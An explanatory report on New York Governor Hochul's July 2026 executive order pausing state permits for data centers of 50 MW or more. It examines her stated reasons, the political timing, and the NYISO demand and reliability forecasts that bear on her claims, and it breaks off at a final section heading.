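# Governor Hochul's stated reasons for New York's 2026 data center moratorium

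## What the order does and who carries it out

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026. The order pauses state environmental permits for data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts (MW) of electricity or more, and gives state agencies a list of rules to work out during the pause. New York became the first state to impose such a pause statewide. In her press release, which WebWire carried as *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers Launched by Governor Kathy Hochul*, Hochul said that data center development threatened to raise utility bills, deplete natural resources and create uncertainty for New Yorkers.

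### Data centers and their electricity

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computer servers that store and process data for people elsewhere. Most are modest in size. The industry calls the very large ones "hyperscale," a term with no fixed lower limit. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order No. 62* (2026) that hyperscale centers are typically larger than 100 MW, while the governor's office applies the word to everything the order covers, from 50 MW up. Another firm, Cuddy & Feder, says in *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* that a 50 MW center typically occupies at least 150,000 square feet, or about three and a half acres.

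Artificial intelligence has made data centers larger because of how developers build and run AI models. To train a large model, they split one calculation across thousands of specialized chips that constantly exchange results. This works best when the chips are close together, which favors one huge site over many small ones. Once the model is in use, answering people's requests takes more computing, day and night. Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, so operators need cooling equipment, often with a steady supply of water. The Associated Press reporter Izaguirre (2026) noted in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* that the biggest sites have so far mostly been built outside New York. Developers have nevertheless asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) of new demand to the state's grid.

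A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment. Energy is the amount it uses over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh) or, for large totals, terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a million MWh. A data center that draws a constant 50 MW uses 438,000 MWh, or about 0.44 TWh, in a year (8,760 hours).

A site at the order's 50 MW threshold uses as much energy as about 64,000 New York homes, or a little under 1 percent of the state's about 7.4 million residential customers. The average New York home used 571 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, or 6,852 a year, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *2024 Average Monthly Bill*. The 2023 average of 566 kilowatt-hours a month, from EIA's *2023 Average Monthly Bill*, gives nearly the same result.

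The figure of 64,000 homes is a ceiling for a 50 MW site, since it assumes full power all year. At an average of 80 percent of full power, the equivalent is about 51,000 homes. The comparison also covers only total energy use, not peak demand. On a hot evening with the air conditioners on, 64,000 homes would together draw well over 50 MW, while the data center's demand stays much flatter through the year. Grid planners need enough power plants to meet the year's highest demand, and enough fuel, wind, water and sun for all the other hours.

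### Who decides what

A large data center in New York needs several separate approvals, and the bodies that give them have quite different jobs.

- The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), a nonprofit, runs the state's grid and wholesale power markets, keeps the list of projects that have asked to connect (the interconnection queue), and judges what large new customers would do to the grid's reliability.
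- The utilities own the local lines, decide how to connect each customer under state rules, and send out the bills.
- The Public Service Commission (PSC) sets utility rates and decides how utilities divide their costs among customers.
- The Department of Public Service (DPS) is the PSC's staff agency, which investigates, consults and drafts, and decides what to recommend to the commissioners.
- The Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) decides on state environmental permits, such as those for air emissions, water and wetlands.
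- Empire State Development (ESD), the state's economic development agency, decides how to run the programs that attract and support employers.
- Towns, cities and counties decide on zoning and building permits.

Utilities cannot simply turn a big customer away. The New York Public Service Commission (PSC) set out the law in its February 2026 *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments*. A utility must serve a building within 100 feet of its electric line once the owner applies in writing and pays. For buildings farther away, the PSC may make the applicant pay for materials and installation. State regulations also make customers pay to install new facilities, including upgrades the connection study shows are necessary. Under the general principle the PSC calls "beneficiary pays," a new customer takes responsibility for the grid upgrades that directly benefit it. In the order, the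 commissioners said they needed to ensure that this principle would keep protecting ratepayers, meaning everyone who pays a utility bill, given the growth they expected from data centers.

### From January to July 2026

- January 13: In her annual State of the State address, Hochul announced a plan named Energize NY Development. Large power users that bring the state few jobs or other benefits would have to pay more for electricity from the grid or generate their own, as Bloomberg Government reported in *New York Tells Data Centers They Must Pay More for Power* (2026).
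- February 12: The PSC opened a formal proceeding, Case 26-E-0045, to carry out the plan. It asked for public comments by April 13 and replies by May 13, and told DPS staff to hold a technical conference before the end of the year and to write a white paper within twelve months.
- June 1: The Responsible Data Center Development Act (the Act) went to its first Assembly committee, according to the legislative tracker PRIA's *New York A 11560*. The next day Carl Heastie, the Assembly speaker, described its one-year moratorium as a compromise with advocates who had wanted three years, as King (2026) reported in *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*.
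- June 4: Both chambers passed the Act. Hochul had said not long before that she thought the matter should be left to municipalities, according to Inside Climate News.
- July 14: Hochul signed the order.

The order did not replace the Act, which had not yet reached the governor in early December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*). On the day Hochul signed the order, one of her staff told reporters that the bill was complicated and that an order "felt like the fastest way to be able to act now" (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*).

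### What the order pauses

Davis Polk's client note, *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), gives the fullest outside account of the provisions. The order covers sites that house computing or telecommunications equipment for storing, processing, distributing or managing data, have features such as backup power, specialized cooling or cybersecurity systems, run around the clock, and "consume or can consume" 50 MW or more. A site that could draw 50 MW therefore meets the threshold even if it normally draws less. A group of facilities on the same or adjoining land counts as one data center, so two 30 MW buildings side by side would also meet it.

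The order exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Research includes quantum computing and biomedical work. Empire AI, the research consortium Hochul launched to develop AI for the public good, is also exempt. Hochul's office said hospitals, research centers and schools typically use less electricity anyway, as King (2026) reported in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*.

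Hochul told DEC to hold applications for all other projects of 50 MW or more "in abeyance", meaning undecided. The hold covers both new construction and expansions, and it applies to applications already waiting and those that arrive after July 14. It has two technical limits that are important to developers.

The pause applies only to discretionary permits, which officials can use their judgment to refuse or attach conditions to. It doesn't cover ministerial permits, which officials must grant to anyone who meets fixed criteria. Davis Wright Tremaine lists certain wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits among those the pause may affect. Davis Polk notes that developers can still file simple registrations or seek coverage under the state's existing general permits for water discharges.

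The other limit is that projects can go on if DEC declared their applications complete before the date of the order. DEC does this once its staff have checked that an application contains everything they need to review it on its merits. Projects that had not reached that stage must wait, even if the developer has already broken ground, because the order has no exemption for projects under construction, as the law firm DLA Piper points out in *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

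Local governments can still issue their own permits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a large project that needs only local approvals, and no discretionary permit from DEC, may not be affected.

### The statewide study

The pause ends when DPS finishes a generic environmental impact statement (GEIS). Under New York's environmental review law, agencies usually study the effects of one project at a time, but a generic statement covers a whole class of projects, here the construction and operation of data centers anywhere in the state. DPS must take public comments and hold a hearing, and the study must cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise, and any disproportionate burden on disadvantaged communities. DPS submits the final version with a findings statement that sets out its conclusions. Under the interpretation in Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide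 Moratorium on Data Centers*, no data center application can have its own review under the same law while that work goes on.

Hochul's press release said the study and the pause would each last up to a year, but the order itself sets no deadline for the study. The New York law firm Phillips Lytle pointed out this mismatch on the day of the signing in *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Davis Polk told its clients to treat the wait as indefinite. According to the press release, the state will lift the pause once the study is done and the standards are final, and projects can then proceed if they meet the standards and obtain their local approvals.

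### The other tasks

DPS has the most to do. Besides the GEIS, it must examine how data centers affect the local distribution network, within the proceeding that the PSC opened in February. That proceeding's deadlines still stand. A technical conference is due by December 31, 2026, and the white paper, with proposals on all aspects of connecting large loads (customers with very high demand), is due by February 12, 2027. The order also gave DPS 60 days, until September 12, to set up a working group on connecting data centers. DPS also had to bring together the companies that own the state's transmission lines to review how they study the effects of large loads, with a report due to the PSC within 90 days, by October 12. Phillips Lytle noted that federal regulators had made a similar demand in June, when they told NYISO and the same companies to justify their methods for connecting large loads.

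The order requires DPS only to "consider" a New York Grid Acceleration Fund, which data center companies would pay into. The lawyers say the fund could require companies to contribute up front to grid improvements, use less power when the grid is under strain (demand response), and support the purchase of new clean energy. It could also include an insurance pool against stranded assets, meaning equipment that a utility builds for a customer who never arrives or leaves early, and which everyone else may then have to pay for. DPS must also consider making data centers pay for new clean power plants or batteries dedicated to their own use. The PSC would still have to decide on any new rates or service rules.

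Besides holding up permits, DEC must report within 12 months on whether the state's water withdrawal rules suit customers as large as data centers, and recommend changes if they do not. These rules govern the taking of water from rivers, lakes and aquifers.

ESD had 60 days to produce a Community Investment Framework, a guide for towns negotiating with developers. It is to cover local infrastructure, wages, local hiring, public reporting and payments into a community fund, which might support schools, child care or help with energy costs. ESD's published outline suggested a contribution of $1 million per megawatt of demand, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review*. That would be $50 million for a site at the 50 MW threshold. The suggested amount is a starting point for bargaining. Towns keep whatever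 power they already had to refuse a data center.

Hochul also announced the same day that she would seek to repeal the sales tax exemptions for very large data centers. She needs the Legislature to do this, and its next session starts in January 2027.

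## What Hochul said, sorted into claims that can be checked

Hochul explained the order in a written statement, a speech at the signing and television interviews. In the statement, quoted in Newsday's *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026), she said the growth of data centers "threatens to hike up utility bills, deplete our natural resources, and create uncertainty." The word "threatens" makes all three reasons predictions, so showing that data centers have not raised New York's bills so far is not enough to refute them.

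Hochul was bolder in her speech in Williamsburg, Brooklyn. The Substack post *NY Becomes First State To Impose Data Center Moratorium* has the longest transcript. She said large AI data centers were "truly threatening to outpace our grid's capacity." She also said they "drive up costs" for local ratepayers, which is a claim about the present. She said they needed "millions of gallons of water, draining the local supplies," added carbon emissions when they ran on fossil fuels, took up "massive amounts of land," and disturbed their neighbors with noise and vibration.

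Two news reports quote one word of the speech differently. WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) quotes Hochul warning of a "deleted water supply," while *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* (Hughes and Chayes, 2026) has "depleted." She almost certainly said "depleted," since her written statement also used the verb "deplete." The other differences between the transcripts don't change any of her claims.

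Later that day, Hochul said on ABC News Live that companies would have to bring their own power or "pay a premium" to use the grid, as Leib (2026) reported in *New York Gov. Kathy Hochul announces moratorium on data centers*. She answered critics who say that slowing AI companies helps China by saying that New York was "doing it in a smart way" and that other states should follow (Leib, 2026).

In other television interviews that week, Hochul gave reasons that were not in the speech. In Grabien's clip *Kathy Hochul*, she said she wanted to save the state's "limited resources" for "the real innovation economy," such as the chip maker Micron, which has a factory project near Syracuse. She also said that the small upstate communities where developers want to build "don't have the negotiating power" to deal with them. In Grabien's *Kathy Hochul on Imposing Data Center Moratorium*, she said that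 the state was "not just the Wild West" and that she had seen data center sites in person and they "dominate."

In Grabien's *Kathy Hochul Issues Statewide Moratoriums for Data Centers*, Hochul said that a single 50 MW company uses as much power as 50,000 homes. This figure is easy to check, and it is about right for a site that averages a little under 80 percent of full power.

### The claims and their tests

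| Claim | Kind | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers threaten to outpace the grid | Forecast | NYISO forecasts in which the projects likely to be built use up the reliability margin | Few projects built, enough new supply, or sites that bring their own power |
| They drive up local bills | Present in the speech, forecast in the statement | Higher power prices or grid costs in New York that analysts can trace to data centers | Bills that rose for other reasons, and new customers who cover their own costs |
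| They use millions of gallons of water | Present | Meter readings and permit applications | Cooling systems that reuse the same water |
| They drain local supplies | Present in the speech, forecast in the statement | Heavy water consumption from a small river, lake or aquifer, above all in a dry summer | A source so large that the loss is negligible |
| They take massive amounts of land, perhaps farmland | Present for size, forecast for farmland | The acreage and earlier use of proposed sites | Sites on old industrial land |
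| They disturb neighbors with noise | Present for running sites, forecast for new ones | Sound levels at the nearest homes | Levels close to the usual background |
| They add carbon when they run on fossil fuel | Present, with a condition | Gas plants that run more, or new ones built, to serve them | New clean power that matches their use hour by hour |
| Small towns lack bargaining power | Present | Towns that accepted poor terms or could not pay for their own experts | Towns that refused projects or won large payments |

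Whether Hochul's claim about the grid is true depends on how likely a shortage must be to count as a threat. Grid operators plan for bad years as well as average ones, so a real chance of a shortage would be enough to confirm her claim, even if none occurred. A long interconnection queue would not be enough, because developers may drop many of the projects in it.

Hochul more likely meant that data centers raise bills wherever they cluster than that they had already raised New Yorkers' bills. The second claim would require a small industry to have had a measurable effect. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation* reports that only four hyperscale data centers were running in the state when she spoke. It also cites the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield, which counted 657 MW of data centers in the New York-New Jersey market at the end of 2025 and 11,275 MW in Virginia.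 State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the Act's Senate sponsor, who also spoke at the signing, took her examples from Virginia. But Virginia's experience is a guide to New York only as far as the two states' power markets and rules for dividing costs are alike.

Hochul's phrase "millions of gallons" of water gives no unit of time. It covers both a site that uses two million gallons a year, or about 5,500 gallons a day, and one that uses two million gallons a day, which is 365 times as much. The phrase can therefore be true of a site too small to worry a reservoir manager. It is more useful to ask whether a site drains local supplies, which depends on the water source as well as the site.

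The carbon claim is close to true by definition, since burning fossil fuel releases carbon dioxide. How companies would power data centers in New York is still an open question. Hochul demands that they bring their own power, but a company could meet that demand with gas turbines.

She also made value judgments, which no measurement can prove or disprove. She didn't want ratepayers "subsidizing" data centers, she thought companies should build only "in places that want them," and she wanted to end their tax breaks. Each judgment still rests on facts. For example, her objection to subsidies is a reason to act only if other customers would pay for the data centers.

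Hochul's preference for employers like Micron assumes that data centers create few jobs for the resources they use. Gonzalez said at the signing that data centers created one permanent job for every $54 million invested between 2020 and 2025. She said that was 168 times the average for other jobs, which would put the average at about $320,000. Her figure leaves out temporary construction work, which the plumbers' and pipefitters' union had in mind when it attacked the order as a job killer.

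### Three meanings of "uncertainty"

Hochul did not explain what she meant by "uncertainty," and the word fits at least three groups of people.

People who live near a proposed site may not know whether the developer will build it, how loud it will be, where its water will come from or what it will do to their town. One can test this reading by looking at what developers have told residents and how often their plans have changed.

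Grid planners must decide years in advance how much supply the state needs, without knowing which data centers will be built. *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers*, an analysis in the Rockland County Business Journal, lists doubt about whether the state can meet the industry's demand among the main drivers of the moratorium. The evidence would be the gap between NYISO's high and low forecasts and the share of past requests that became working sites.

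Workers are unsure what AI will do to their jobs, and Hochul raised this at the signing. "The threat of job displacement is real," she said, and she mentioned a state commission she had set up to study AI and work. Axios' *Hochul's business-friendly data center plan* (2026) reports that in August she held a roundtable with women whose jobs AI is affecting. One was Lynn Brooks, a health insurance claims processor and union steward, who saw a use for AI but did not want it to replace her team. Don Levy, director of the Siena Research Institute, a polling group at Siena University, told Newsday that people's views on data centers also depend on whether they expect AI to help them or feel threatened by it.

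The first two readings fit Hochul's sentence better. She said that data center development creates the uncertainty, which is plainly true for a site's neighbors and for grid planners. Workers' uncertainty comes from the AI software. A claims processor in western New York can lose work to an AI model that runs in Virginia, so she can learn little about her own prospects from the number of data centers in New York.

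### How her position changed

Hochul worried about the cost of data centers well before a moratorium was close to passing in Albany. By December 2025 she was growing more skeptical of an industry that received tax breaks, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Grows Skeptical of Data Centers as Energy Costs Rise* (2025). In January she said that data centers were raising electricity demand "faster than the grid can keep up" and pushing costs onto families and small businesses, Bloomberg reported. Her remedy then was Energize NY Development, the plan to make some large users pay more or generate their own power. She still wanted to attract the industry, and the plan included steps to connect new facilities to the grid faster.

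In May she opposed a pause. "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium," she told reporters, adding that she did not want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). On May 28 she called the siting of data centers "a local decision for municipalities" (French, 2026, *New York's governor doesn't support statewide data center moratorium*). She did not rule out changing her position, saying that she was looking at the issue "intensely." Her objections were about who should decide and how New York would look to business. She did not deny that data centers could cause the problems the bill's supporters described.

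A week later the Legislature passed the Act, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Both totals were just above the two-thirds that each chamber needs to override a veto (42 and 100 votes). Lawmakers who vote for a bill don't always vote to override, but Hochul could no longer be sure that a veto would hold. Environmental groups kept pressing her, and on July 10 an advocate at Earthjustice, an environmental law group, dismissed her promises to protect ratepayers as "platitudes" in readMedia's press release *Governor Hochul* (2026). Hochul signed the order four days later.

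Hochul explained the change by saying that New York had 30 applications pending and that the size of the projects helped convince her to "step back and let the state take control," Campbell reported. (Inside Climate News counted 39.) The dates make this hard to accept as the whole explanation. Developers had requested nearly 12 GW by May, including more than 8 GW in 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. Most of that demand therefore came before her January speech, and nearly all of it came before she ruled out a flat moratorium. She may have learned the details late, but the biggest public change between late May and mid-July was the Legislature's vote.

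Much of her policy stayed the same. In July she still wanted data centers to supply their own power or pay extra, and she still said towns should make the final decision on whether to accept them. She added the statewide pause and a much longer list of reasons that included water, land and noise.

### The election

The governorship and all 213 seats in the Legislature were up for election in November. Bloomberg Government's *New York Moving One-Year Pause on Data Centers* (2026) described the lawmakers behind the bill as "election-wary." They had some reason to think voters would approve of it.

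The Siena Research Institute (2026) asked 1,120 registered voters from June 17 to 23 whether measures from the legislative session would be good or bad for New York. One was "A one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centers." Forty-six percent thought it would be good for the state, 21 percent thought it would be bad, 17 percent were in the middle, and 16 percent didn't know or refused to answer. Democrats favored it by 53 to 16 percent, Republicans by 40 to 27, and independents and members of other parties by 40 to 24. Opinion was nearly identical in New York City, its suburbs and upstate. Fifty-eight percent of people in union households thought it would be good, compared with 42 percent in other households, even though some construction unions opposed a pause.

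WSHU (2026) reported the 46 percent as a majority, but it was below 50 percent even with the poll's 3.6-point margin of error added. The moratorium was the second least popular of the seven measures in the poll, while 67 percent thought the state's utility rebate checks would be good for New York. Levy told Newsday that the third of voters with no firm view on data centers "could be wooed."

Hochul featured the moratorium in her campaign advertisements and used it to set herself apart from Bruce Blakeman, her Republican opponent, who had called the idea "too broad" in June and wanted to judge each application separately. President Trump helped make the moratorium a partisan issue when he called the order a "terrible decision" two days after she signed it, as King (2026) reported in *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium*. In early October she defended the pause near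 a proposed site in Dutchess County, according to *Hochul defends data center permit pause after Hudson Valley farm roundtable* (2026). She told Axios in August that she was not designing her policy with politics in mind, but she also said, "I want Democrats to win," and encouraged others in her party to adopt the approach if it helped them.

There is a good case that the election affected Hochul's decision, or at least its timing, but it is harder to show that she needed the moratorium to win. She was already ahead of Blakeman by 52 to 32 percent in June, according to Siena Research Institute's *Hochul Favorability & Approval Ratings Edge Up* (2026). In August, after the order, the Siena Research Institute (2026) put her lead at 10 points. The June poll covered all registered voters and the August poll only likely voters, so the two figures don't show that the order reduced her support,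 but they give no sign that it increased it either.

Siena found in August that voters supported Hochul's moratorium by two to one, and in September that 63 percent would not want a data center in their area after it ended. Few of them were choosing a governor on that basis, though. In October, 2 percent of likely voters told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI data centers mattered most to their vote, against 22 percent for the economy and 19 percent for the cost of living. Hochul tied the moratorium to these larger concerns by presenting it as a way to hold down household costs. Many people were worried about those costs, and in July, 59 percent of respondents in Empire Center's *Opinion Poll 2026* (2026) wanted the state to require data centers to take steps to keep energy prices from rising.

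Hochul won in November by about 20 points, or 1.2 million votes (Campbell, 2026, *Gov. Hochul won with a mandate from voters*). That was the same as her lead in June. Christina Greer, a political scientist at Fordham University, told Campbell that votes for Hochul were hard to separate from votes against Trump in a year when Democrats did well across the country. The result is therefore very weak evidence of what voters thought of the moratorium.

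Hochul also had to consider businesses. Her order covers sites from 50 MW, while the Act would cover sites from 20 MW. Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group, a nonprofit, told Inside Climate News that her plan was about halfway between the technology industry and her constituents. The trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, complained in July that twelve months was "far too long." By October its president, Julie Samuels, preferred Hochul's approach to the Legislature's and called it "pretty moderate." The order suited a governor seeking reelection because it was popular with voters and tolerable to the industry.

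Hochul's motives don't make her claims false. They have no bearing, for example, on whether New York will have enough power on a hot evening in 2030. Voters may have been right to worry about their bills, and Hochul may have been slow to agree with them. Her motives matter more when her word is the main evidence, as it is for her account of why she changed her mind. They are also a reason to look for what she left out. A candidate defending a pause has little reason to emphasize the local taxes a data center might pay, or the fixed grid costs a large new customer could help cover.

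## How much electricity is being asked for, and whether the grid can supply it

Hochul's claim that large data centers are "truly threatening to outpace our grid's capacity" can be right only if developers build many of them, and they have asked to. According to *Power Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of the grid operator, NYISO, its interconnection queue held six large loads totaling 1,045 MW in 2022 and 51 totaling 12,670 MW on May 1, 2026. New York's peak demand in 2025 was 31,405 MW, so the queued projects would add about 40 percent to it if they all opened and drew full power during that peak.

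NYISO's forecasters expect up to about 2,880 MW of this new demand to be on the system by 2040, less than a quarter of the amount in the queue.

Developers completed far less than that in the past decade. In its *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026), Potomac Economics, the independent firm that monitors NYISO's markets, counted about 500 MW of large loads that had entered service in ten years, most of it cryptocurrency mining.

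| Large loads | Power (MW) | Share of the 2025 peak |
|---|---|---|
| In the queue, 2022 | 1,045 | 3% |
| In the queue, May 2026 | 12,670 | 40% |
| Expected on the system by 2040 | up to about 2,880 | 9% |
| Under construction, May 2026 | 110 to 300 | 1% or less |
| Entered service in the past decade | about 500 | 2% |

Only one of the 51 projects was under construction in May. Judging from NYISO's chart of the queue, that project's demand is between 110 and 300 MW. Another 17 had passed the system impact study, in which engineers assess how a new customer would affect the high-voltage network. The other 33 had not finished that study, and 20 of them were still waiting for it to start.

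The projects in the queue only partly overlap with those that Hochul's order covers. Large loads must join the queue if they exceed 10 MW and connect to the main transmission network, or exceed 80 MW and connect to a utility's local lines. A 60 MW data center on local lines would fall under the order but might never appear in the queue. The queue also includes chip factories, hydrogen plants and other manufacturers, which the order exempts.

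The "nearly 12 GW" that appears in accounts of the order is most likely an earlier total for all large loads, not just data centers. Potomac Economics put the whole queue, factories included, at over 12 GW in March, with over 8 GW requested in 2025 alone. Linklaters gave the same 8 GW as part of its "nearly 12 GW." For data centers alone to reach nearly 12 GW, all the other projects in the May queue would have to total less than about 1 GW. That is possible, since data centers probably make up most of the queue. Inside Climate News counted 39 data center applications.

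### Why requests and forecasts both mislead

A place in the queue for a grid connection costs little compared with a data center, so a developer can ask several utilities for power, often in different states, and build only where it gets the best offer. Planners in each place may then count the same data center. Other requests are speculative, such as those from landowners who have no tenant and hope a promised grid connection will attract one. Developers also tend to request the most power a site could ever need, years before it is full of servers.

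In Texas, an extreme case, the large-load queue had reached 438 GW by June 2026, and almost 90 percent of it was data centers, according to Walton (2026), in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. The queue is several times the most power Texans have ever used at once. Closer to New York, the grid operator PJM, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and several other states, lowered its forecast of peak demand through 2032, partly because it had vetted data center requests more carefully, the American Public Power Association reported. PJM's head of planning still called the growth rate higher than any in recent decades.

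NYISO's forecast could still be too low. The main forecast in NYISO's *2026 Gold Book Forecast Graphs* (2026) includes only certain projects from the queue, plus some from outside it, and a separate high-demand forecast includes additional projects. The average project in the queue is about 250 MW, so six more than expected would raise the 2040 figure by half. They could also arrive with little warning, since a developer can often build a data center faster than anyone can build the power plant or transmission line to serve it.

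The 500 MW from the past decade is a poor guide to future demand, because most of it came from cryptocurrency and the rush of AI-related requests began only recently. NYISO already assumes that large loads will arrive about four times as fast, at roughly 200 MW a year through 2040 rather than 50. National forecasts are no more certain. Grid Strategies warned in its *National Load Growth Report 2025* that the national forecast through 2030 might be too high or too low. In a 2026 review of another national forecast, it argued that data centers might need significantly less power than planners expected.

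Even at the pace NYISO expects, large loads account for nearly all of the near-term growth. The analytics firm Modo Energy (2026) attributed to these loads the whole 10.8 TWh increase that NYISO had forecast through 2030. The state's other customers would together use slightly less electricity, as appliances became more efficient and more homes got solar panels.

### What 9,000 megawatts means

Megawatts measure power, not energy, and confusing the two can exaggerate or understate these numbers. Senator Gonzalez said that 9,000 MW was a third of the energy New York uses in a year. She may have meant its share of peak demand, since 9,000 MW is about 29 percent of the 2025 peak.

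The share of yearly energy is larger. New York used 151.1 TWh in 2025, according to Gold Book data in NYISO's annual report. Data centers that drew 9,000 MW all year would use 78.8 TWh, or about 52 percent of that total. If they averaged 80 percent of full power, they would use about 42 percent. Gonzalez's figure was therefore too low for yearly energy.

The two shares differ because New York's average demand in 2025, about 17,200 MW, was a little more than half of its peak. The share of the peak is the relevant one for Hochul's claim about the grid's capacity.

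### Why the margin was thin in 2026

New York had little power to spare in the summer of 2026. NYISO expected to have 34,615 MW of supply available when demand peaked, according to Oil & Energy's *New York Electric Grid Faces Narrow Reliability Margin Heading Into Summer* (2026). It forecast that demand would peak at 31,578 MW, and it had to hold another 2,620 MW in reserve in case a large plant or line failed.

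34,615 − 31,578 − 2,620 = 417 MW

This reliability margin was the lowest in recent history. It equals 1.3 percent of the forecast peak, or the demand of eight data centers at the order's 50 MW threshold. It is calculated for ordinary summer weather. A severe heat wave would raise demand and could use up the margin even if no new data centers opened.

In 2019 the margin was 2,227 MW, according to the Regional Plan Association's *Reviewing NYISO's Power Trends Report*, so it fell by 1,810 MW in seven years. Over the same period, plants with 4.4 GW of capacity shut down and the state gained only 2.9 GW of new capacity. The net loss of 1.5 GW equals about five-sixths of the fall in the margin.

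That estimate is rough because the figures for closures and additions use each plant's full capacity, while the margin depends on how much power the plants can deliver on a hot day. Much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which often produce less than their full capacity when demand peaks. The change in power plants could therefore account for even more of the decline than estimated.

Rising demand explains much less of the fall in the margin. The 2025 peak was the highest since 2016, so New York's grid had already met a similar peak nine years earlier. The forecast for 2026 was only 173 MW higher. Homes and businesses added nearly 6,000 MW of rooftop and community solar after 2019, which helped hold down demand on the grid. The 500 MW of large loads that entered service in the past decade could account for at most about a quarter of the fall, even if they all ran at full power during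 the peak.

State policy contributed considerably to the decline. NYISO cites the closure of the Indian Point nuclear plant and DEC's emissions rule for "peakers," old plants that run mainly when demand is highest. In 2021, DEC also denied permits for a new gas plant of about 536 MW at the Danskammer site in Newburgh because it would have conflicted with the state's climate law. There were good reasons to close the peakers. During a three-day heat wave in June 2025, old gas turbines produced about 2.5 percent of the energy from New York City's power plants but 28 percent of their nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Still, the thin margin in 2026 results mostly from plant closures, and Hochul did not mention this when she blamed data centers for straining the grid.

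### The shortage forecast for the 2030s

Hochul's claim is much stronger as a forecast. In November, NYISO published its 2026 Reliability Needs Assessment, a ten-year outlook it produces every two years. The Post Journal's *ISO projects statewide power shortfall for first time* (2026) reported that no earlier assessment had projected a statewide shortage. New York would be short by 225 MW in 2033 and by more than 1,850 MW in 2036.

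In this study, a shortage means that the grid no longer meets the state's reliability standard. The standard allows customers to lose power for lack of supply on an expected 0.1 days a year at most, or one day in ten years. *2026 RNA* (Popa and Burrell, 2026), a presentation of the draft results, gives an expected 0.074 days for 2032, 0.115 for 2033 and 0.596 for 2036. The 2036 figure amounts to about six days in ten years. At that level, some customers would lose power for about two hours in an average year, and about 11 of every million MWh needed would not be supplied.

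Those odds already account for emergency measures, such as lower voltage, public appeals to save power, and help from neighboring grids. Without the neighbors' help, New York would miss the standard in every year from 2027. The planners assume this help will shrink from 3,500 to 2,500 MW by 2036 because the neighbors' own demand is growing.

In 2033 almost all of the risk falls in the summer, but by 2036 winter, when data centers also need power, accounts for 40 percent of it. More people will heat their homes with electricity, and the planners assume that about 5,400 MW of gas plants will be unable to get fuel at the winter peak, when gas companies give priority to heating customers.

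Data centers account for about 1,700 MW of the demand behind the 2036 shortage. Manufacturers add another 1,000 MW, according to *When data centers use power could shape New York's grid shortfall* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. NYISO treats about 2,600 MW of old power plants as unavailable by 2036. It also expects the New York Power Authority, a state-owned utility, to close 517 MW of small gas plants.

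The state faces a serious shortage in 2036 only if it both adds the data centers and loses the old plants. By rough subtraction, the shortage of 1,850 MW would shrink to about 150 MW without the data centers' 1,700 MW. If the 2,600 MW of old plants kept running reliably, the shortage would probably disappear even with all the expected data centers in operation.

NYISO counts an old plant as a risk once it passes the age by which 95 percent of similar plants have retired. Some owners may keep theirs running longer, and the Regional Plan Association describes NYISO's forecasts as conservative by design, because NYISO's job is to prepare for the worst case. NYISO is more optimistic about new supply, and assumes that developers will complete about 6,200 MW of proposed solar, wind and storage projects. But queues for power plants also overstate how much will be built. Since 2019, more than 100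 clean energy projects totaling over 14,000 MW have finished NYISO's connection process, and only 14 of them, totaling 4,561 MW, are now under construction.

NYISO has also predicted shortages before and then withdrawn them. In 2024 it found that New York City would be short by 97 MW for three hours on the peak day in 2034. In May 2025 it cut its forecast of the city's demand by 200 MW, which eliminated the predicted shortage, according to the New York State Reliability Council's 2025 review (NYSRC (2026)). NYISO had also dropped a possible statewide shortage in 2034 from the 2024 study before finishing it, partly because planners decided that some large customers could use less at peak times, as the headline of RTO Insider's *NYISO* indicates. Another 200 MW cut would nearly eliminate the shortage now forecast for 2033, but would make little difference to the one forecast for 2036, which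 is about eight times as large.

NYISO ran a scenario in which new data centers could cut their use at peak times, and the projected 2036 shortage fell from 1,850 to about 850 MW. An AI company might reduce its use by pausing a training run for a few hours or switching to batteries. But Potomac Economics found that most large loads in the queue had no plans to cut their use at the peak or to build their own power plants on site.

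NYISO reached a similar conclusion in its longer-range study, the System & Resource Outlook. T&D World's *NYISO Outlook Calls for Major Grid Investments* reported that demand grew faster than new supply in all of the study's scenarios. Hochul is also pursuing new nuclear plants, but NYISO regards nuclear power as a longer-term solution.

On July 14, Hochul said that data centers threaten to outpace the grid. The draft results that NYISO presented nine days later support her, if "threaten" refers to the years from about 2033. Data centers were not yet outpacing the grid when she spoke. Her claim holds for the 1,700 MW that NYISO expects, even if developers don't build everything in the queue.

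### Do New York City's problems matter upstate?

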